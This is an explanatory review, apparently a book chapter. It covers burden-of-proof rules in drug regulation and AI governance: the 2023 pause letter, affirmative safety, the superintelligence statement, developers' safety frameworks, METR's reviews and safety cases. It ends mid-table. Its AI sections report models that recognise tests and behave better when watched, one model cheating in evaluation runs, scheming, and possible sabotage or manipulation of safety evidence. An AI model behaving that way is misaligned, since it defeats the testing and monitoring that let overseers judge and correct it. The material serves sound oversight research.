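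By 2020, fees from applicants covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on drug review. Like the rating agencies, the FDA was being paid by the companies it judged, but a drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient FDA, and it pays the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. The remaining weakness is that Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its targets with the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead charged applicants by the hour, at a rate of nearly $280 in 2020, which gave it no financial reason to finish a review early.

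Conditional approval lets a product onto the market on weaker evidence if the company promises to supply the rest. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases because they improve an early sign, such as tumour size. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) looked at 93 such approvals for cancer drugs and found that later trials had shown longer survival in 19. Many of the others rested on another early sign or were still waiting for results. Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and it stayed on sale until 2023 although a large trial had shown in 2019 that it did not work. Once a product is on the market, the company no longer gains from finishing the trial quickly, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval.

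A blunter remedy is automatic approval when time runs out. The 1938 drug law worked this way, and Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. A busier or less stubborn reviewer would have approved it by doing nothing. Congress tried the opposite default in 1984. It banned burying untreated hazardous waste from fixed dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. This gave industry a reason to want the EPA to finish, and the agency issued most of the standards by the last deadline in 1990.

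Sunset clauses end a rule or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. About three dozen American states adopted them for their agencies after Colorado did so in 1976, and about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. The most famous agency to end this way was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and, as Stigler noted, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In 1978 Congress passed a law that removed the board's powers in stages and closed it at the start of 1985. Carpenter and Moss think the board probably came closer than any other American regulator to meeting their test for capture, though even there they find the industry's intent hard to prove.

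## The call to build AI only when confident, 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, a company in the United States or Europe needed nobody's approval to train or release a general-purpose AI model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wanted to change this. In an open letter on 22 March, it called on developers to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter. No leading developer paused, but the letter started an argument about the burden of proof that was still going on in late 2025.

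### What the 2023 letter asked for

The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI only once "we" are confident in its effects, and said this confidence must be "well justified". Sincere optimism or a company's good reputation would not be enough, but the letter gives no example of what would be. Its wording only partly settles the five questions that any burden of proof raises.

| Question | What the letter settles | What it leaves open |
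|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | Development waits, so in effect those who want to build | Whether developers or outside experts do the testing |
| What must they show? | Positive effects and manageable risks | Positive for whom, and whether "manageable" means unlikely or controllable |
| How strong must the evidence be? | Stronger for systems with larger potential effects | Any figure or method |
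| Who judges it? | Independent experts oversee safety protocols, and "unelected tech leaders" should not decide alone | Who appoints the experts, and what happens if they disagree |
| What happens meanwhile? | A pause of at least six months, which governments impose if companies don't | What happens if the six months end and nobody is confident |

The condition covers development as well as release, which makes it harder to meet than the rules for drugs. A drug company can test a drug that already exists, but a developer that has to justify confidence before training has only earlier models, small trial versions and its plans as evidence.

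In the Technical University of Munich's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interviewer asked Urs Gasser, who studies technology regulation at the university, when anyone could predict an AI system's effects well enough for such a rule to make sense. Gasser replied that good and bad uses of a technology have always been hard to foresee. He preferred to ban a few applications, such as autonomous weapons, and to manage the risks of the rest at every stage from development to use. This approach replaces one large decision with many small ones, which suits harms that people can notice and correct, such as biased answers, but offers less protection against irreversible harms.

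One signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appealed to the precautionary principle in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that even the leading experts could not be absolutely certain that nobody would use such powerful tools in catastrophic ways. On its own, this argument would support the strong version of the principle, which no product could satisfy. But Bengio also wanted people to weigh each risk by its size and probability, which is closer to the D / (D + B) rule.

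### Moving the burden to developers

In 2023 much of the discussion about checking AI models assumed that a small team would test each model for dangerous abilities, and that the company could release it if the team found none. That year Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He wanted developers to show a government body, or one approved by government, that their models were safe, as drug companies do for their drugs. He reasoned that a disaster could be permanent, whereas waiting would only delay the benefits by years or decades. He also argued that tests might miss a danger, especially if a model concealed it, and that developers had far more money and expertise than outside testers.

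Who carries the burden of proof matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test detects the danger 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 9%. That result lets the model go ahead if the testers must prove danger, but it isn't enough if the developer must show that the chance is below 2%. Three tests that find nothing would lower the chance to about 1.6%, provided that each test's chance of missing the danger is independent of the others.

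Critics replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so the rule would amount to a ban on AI development. They thought demanding proof made sense only where people already knew that some designs were safe and the maker had to show that it had used one. This is an objection more to the standard of proof than to putting the burden on developers. A developer could probably show that a modest model was unlikely to be dangerous. But developers may well have been unable to prove that the most capable models of 2023 were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," in which case requiring that proof would have amounted to a ban on those models.

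One suggestion was to call it a "burden of evidence" instead. A company might report how hard it had tried to attack its own model and that it had found no serious problem. Companies could do this, but it gives up much of what Wasil wanted, because failing to find danger would again be grounds for release. Still, the company would have to search for problems, and someone else could judge whether it had searched hard enough.

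Wasil preferred to be flexible about the kind of evidence. For instance, a developer might argue from the details of its training method that the model was not deceptive, without relying on tests of its behaviour. This flexibility partly addresses another worry, that a fixed set of tests could become the definition of safety and leave developers with little reason to deal with dangers the tests missed.

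Some people agreed with Wasil about the burden of proof but preferred aviation to drugs as a model, because the FDA had kept useful medicines from patients. One reply was that too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while too much caution about drugs leads to deaths. If advanced AI would bring large medical benefits, too much caution by its regulator would also lead to deaths, whichever model the regulator copied.

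A strict rule could also let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose a rule stops a careful company that would have built a powerful system first, with a 2% chance of catastrophe. A careless company abroad might then build one with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The rule reduces the overall risk only if the careless company has less than a 20% chance of building its system. Nobody knew the real figures, and this calculation leaves out whatever researchers might learn during the delay.

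Bengio thought the less cautious companies already had the advantage without a rule, because the release of ChatGPT had intensified competition. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation that would hold everyone to the same standard. That answers the objection within one country, but not for a developer in a country that refuses to take part. Bengio hoped international treaties, like those on nuclear weapons, would deal with that problem.

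### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, replaced "safe" with a narrower claim, that certain risks stay below a set limit. Regulators would choose the risks and the limits. Before building or deploying a high-risk system, its developer would have to present evidence that its activities met them. The limits that Wasil and colleagues listed were only illustrations:

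| Risk | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI escaping human control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation that threatens democracy, or widespread discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extreme concentration of power, or an unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures have no time period, and it matters whether a limit applies per model, per company or per year. If ten developers each released five models a year, and each model carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of a biological catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. The examples also omit how confident a regulator must be that the risk is below the limit.

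*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a different kind of limit, under which the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This counts only the risk that the system adds, so a developer would not be responsible for dangers that would exist without it. But many small increases could add up to a large risk.

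Wasil and colleagues described several kinds of evidence that a developer could offer:

- **Behaviour.** Developers would test the model on many varied inputs, including deliberate attacks. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a model for a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to give answers that the novice would believe.
- **Internal workings.** Testers might prepare 100 models that give identical answers, some of which follow instructions only when they seem to be under observation. The developer would have to pick those out by examining what happens inside them.
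- **Training.** A mathematical proof might show that a method of building models guarantees some property of the result.
- **Organisation.** A company would show that it protects its model files from theft, that its staff report problems, and that it could respond quickly to an emergency.

At the time, developers could supply behavioural evidence far more easily than the other technical kinds. Wasil and colleagues wrote that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier models. They did not explain how to turn any of this evidence into a probability. By the 3/p rule, testing alone could support a limit of 1 in 100,000 only after 300,000 realistic trials with no failure, and a realistic trial of a risk such as an economic shock would need a whole economy.

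The approach differs from the AI risk guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST advised companies to stop developing a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST did not specify how much risk is acceptable. Wasil and colleagues would make the principle binding and have a regulator decide when a company had satisfied it. (A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, is one way of presenting the evidence.)

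### Who should set the limit, and how low

Experts seem to agree that neither AI companies nor governments should set risk thresholds alone, though they object more strongly to companies doing so. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, and the same statement about governments averaged −0.42. The highest-rated statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold.

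Respondents did not agree on how to justify a particular limit, and 32% had no view on whether limits should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have led respondents to assume that thresholds were suitable.

Members of the public, at least in Australia, want the limit to be very low. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the results of a survey of 933 Australians:

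- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

By the D / (D + B) rule, someone who refuses a 1% risk must consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as losing those benefits. That is reasonable for someone thinking of everyone alive and of future generations, but it is harder to explain as self-interest. A 40-year-old who expected to live to 80 would lose 0.4 years of life on average from a 1% chance of dying now, and would gain almost 20. Some respondents may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, and they gave up nothing by refusing a hypothetical offer.

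Noetel's comparison with aviation is weaker than the survey. He writes that expert forecasts put the risk from AI at 4,000 times that of flying, equivalent to five airliners crashing every day. Flying kills about 150 people a year, which implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. The figure presumably comes from averaging expected deaths over the years, based on forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. An AI regulator would have only such forecasts to work from, whereas aviation regulators have a long record of real crashes.

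The definition of a catastrophe also affects estimates of its probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include both a financial loss of more than $100 billion and more than a million deaths, and the financial loss is much easier to imagine happening within five years. A regulator would probably want separate limits for the two.

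### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed a different condition in its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

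The new statement replaces the 2023 letter's requirement of confidence with one of agreement. Agreement is easier to observe, but scientists can agree and be wrong, or a few can reject good evidence and prevent agreement. Public buy-in is not evidence of safety, and requiring it gives the public a veto even over a system that every expert considers safe.

When a survey is used to measure scientific consensus, the result depends heavily on which scientists answer. In 2023, a survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the audience of an event at Harvard was asked a similar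 question beforehand. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event on this subject are also likely to be more worried than most.

About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey, and 2,778, or roughly 14%, took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction.

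Even with full participation, somebody would have to decide whose opinion counts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents survey evidence that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be a reason to count only safety specialists, but they might never reach a consensus, because people who were already worried are more likely to specialise in safety. Counting every AI researcher would include many whose employers want to build the technology.

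Public buy-in is easier to measure, but existing polls don't measure it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it. A summary that a reader posted under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) uses the stricter words "until it is proven". Under either wording, the poll shows support for a condition, but it doesn't show how many people would accept superintelligence once scientists said the condition was met.

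Only 5% of those polled supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

The statement does not specify who decides whether either condition has been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could meet that demand.

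The blogger thezvi, who also signed the statement, collected the main objections and replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also thought enforcing it would take global coordination, which could be dangerous in itself.

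Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. thezvi doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Read that way, the statement amounts to a call for affirmative safety, and someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

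One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Recombinant DNA came fairly close on the scientific side, since within about six years of the Asilomar meeting many people thought the early fears were exaggerated. AI may take longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks "could easily take decades", even with heavy investment in research.

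The biologists also continued most of their experiments while they learned, and could test weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. Researchers could study less capable AI systems in a similar way, but would then have to show that the results also applied to a system that outperformed everyone. Ball's objection is strongest here, because a ban on experiments with systems close to superintelligence could block the evidence needed to lift it, while allowing those experiments would create some of the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

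## AI developers judging their own models, 2023 to 2026

No leading developer paused after the 2023 letter, and for most of the next three years developers decided whether their models were safe enough to release under safety frameworks they had written themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed the idea, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require developers to publish one.

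### From test results to a decision

A framework starts from capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Staff test new models against the thresholds and try to bring out their full abilities, since a weaker test could miss some of them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's files. Someone at the company then decides whether the protections are good enough to go ahead.

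The details differ between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. (In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described its 2025 document as still the foundation of its approach.)

| Developer | What it must show for release | What it must show for internal use | Who decides |
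|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published risk analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Nothing in public beforehand; an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, if the model reaches "High" | Security controls at "High", and full safeguards during development at "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
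| Google DeepMind | A safety case, if the model reaches a "critical capability level" | A safety case for large-scale use, if the model reaches such a level in AI research | An internal governance body |

At all three companies, employees gather the evidence and more senior colleagues judge it. Anthropic's two decision-makers tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders meant to hold the company to its public mission, but normally only after they have decided. A model used inside an AI company can do harm before any customer sees it. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model might manipulate how staff train its successors, or the evidence they use to assess its safety.

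None of the frameworks gives a number for how sure decision-makers must be. OpenAI uses the word "sufficiently", DeepMind wants risks at a manageable level, and Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards hardly mention the level of assurance. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That rating already took safeguards into account, so the new rule is not necessarily looser, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI has followed it.

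### When tests could not rule danger out

The first frameworks mostly worked the way Akash Wasil had criticised. A company could release a model with ordinary protections unless tests showed it to be dangerous. The tests were sometimes weak. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It also could not confirm the safety margin its first policy had promised, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in effective training compute.

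In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" the thresholds. Anyone who wanted to treat a model as ordinary now had to make that case, and in May 2025 Anthropic failed to make it for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%.

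Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold of giving significant help to people with basic technical training. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 with stronger filters and security. The trial was suggestive at best, because each average had a margin of error of 13 points either way and a good written plan doesn't show that anyone could carry it out.

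OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other software. It had found that an earlier research tool, without safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new agent crossed the "High" threshold, but applied the protections for that level.

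"We cannot rule it out" is a precautionary standard, much like the Rio Declaration's, and it made sense here because the precaution was a small burden compared with the possible harm. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, adding protections does 1, and holding the model back does 100. By the D / (D + B) rule, protections that work are worth adding if the chance of danger is above about 0.1%, but holding the model back is worth it only above about 9%. A developer who put the chance at 2% should add the protections and release the model.

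Neither company applied the same standard to whether the protections would work. Nobody can rule out that a determined attacker will get past a filter, so a developer that held back every model whose protections might fail would never release a capable one. In 2025, both companies therefore required strong proof from anyone who wanted weaker protections, but did not require proof that the stronger ones were enough.

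By early 2026 Anthropic had the same trouble with a different threshold, the ability to automate AI research. It wrote on 10 February that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. As another precaution that took little effort, it still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which is roughly what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

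### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had promised that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that under this promise Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

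The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal AI development, assess its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

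Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Like the earlier argument about a careful company and a careless rival, this one depends for its strength on how likely the rival is to take the lead. Anthropic gave no figure for that likelihood. It wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

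It kept a commitment to delay in two cases, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

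Neither case applies if several developers are close together and one of them has weak protections. Anthropic says that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it is not required to. The change also moved the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to wait if it could not show that its protections were adequate, but now it has to wait only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely have.

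A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If normal progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase each year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools that only offset a slowdown would not count. If progress from other sources fell by half and AI made up the difference, AI would account for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

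Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. One was Zvi, the blogger who had collected the arguments about the superintelligence statement. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. The commitment was never absolute, because Anthropic had always been free to amend its policy. But people outside the company can hardly rely on a promise to stop if the company may withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

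The dispute came up again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February revision. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do.

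On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next Claude model from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

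These delays show that a company can hold back its models without a binding commitment. They also show how much still depends on the company's own opinion, since the policy doesn't specify what result would have forced a delay or what would end one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the cost of this delay may have been small.

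### Risk reports and their reviewers

The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses the risk remaining after its protections and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic had tried this format in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) reviewed that argument.

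METR later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objects to much of the reasoning.

One major objection concerned the tests for harmful goals in the model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, although it had not checked the two in the same way.

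Anthropic revised its report within three weeks, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Several significant objections remained, and the conclusion stayed the same. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool, instead of about 10%.

The other major objection concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey to show that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three people said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16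 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this:

- One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.
- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, and the result would have looked the same.
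- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it read only summaries of the conversations.

With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Some of this evidence could not have existed before the model's release. A regulator that put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, would have had good reason to refuse approval or ask for more. (The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then released only to selected organisations.)

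Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both reviews but didn't use it, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants to limit this right to removing sensitive details, since a reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. To show that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", it uses experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of these kinds of evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Anthropic's policy warns that a deceptive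 AI could manipulate the evidence used to judge it.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. The policy requires such a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally.

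### How much risk the frameworks accept

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

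| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Protections against risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The large gap in governance suggests many companies could improve quickly. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, a long-established practice elsewhere. Most scored close to zero for finding previously unidentified risks. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

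The scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they did. The criteria come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study, so a different group might have graded differently. Anthropic scored 34% for the version of its policy that still included the commitment to pause.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that conventional risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk before estimating the risk and comparing the two. They found that safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established methods or may even undermine them. A developer that sets no limit in advance can decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. Anthropic's risk reports allow this because they explain whether the benefits justify the risks but don't have to meet a limit set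 in advance.

Developers can also weaken their safety standards by counting only "marginal risk", the danger their model adds to that already posed by other models. Suppose two companies each offer a poorly protected model, and help from either one would raise a group's chance of carrying out a successful attack from 1% to 3%. Either company could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, because the attackers would use the other's, even though the two models together have tripled the chance of success.

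Stelling and colleagues warn that judging risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it acknowledges this publicly and keeps its own protections stronger. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

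A better check is to estimate the risk if every developer behaved the same way. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 report and claimed that the risk from automated research would still be very low, and METR agreed. The two companies in the example would get a more worrying result, because attackers would have a 3% chance of success if every developer protected its models as poorly as they do.

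## Safety cases for AI, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. Safety cases are attractive for AI because a developer who claims to be confident has to set out its reasons step by step, and reviewers can then challenge them.

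### The parts of a case and the kinds of argument

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain what a case for an AI model would contain:

- The objective defines "safe enough". In their sample, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million a year.
- The claims break the objective into smaller statements that would together establish it, for example that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.
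- The arguments explain why the claims add up to the objective and why the evidence supports them.
- The evidence includes test results, expert opinions and records of company procedures.
- The scope sets the conditions, such as who may use the model and which safeguards are running. If these change too much, the developer needs a new case.

Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof. The developer must also justify its own framework by explaining why a model that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough. Testing alone could never establish the sample objective, because the 3/p rule would require 30 million years without the event in question, so the developer has to rely mostly on argument.

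A developer can argue that a model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on the first argument, because developers already had tests for it. That argument stops working as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make it for Claude Opus 4 and relied on stronger safeguards instead.

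Good behaviour is the hardest of these to show. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A new training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who relied on that result would still have to explain why the remaining rate is acceptable and why the rate would be the same outside the tests.

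### A small case about biological weapons

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a case for a model that could, without safeguards, help a novice create a dangerous pathogen. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, identity checks and account bans. A simplified version has six claims:

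| Claim | What it rests on | Where a reviewer would press |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices create a pathogen | Tests of ability, interpreted by experts | Could it also help trained biologists? |
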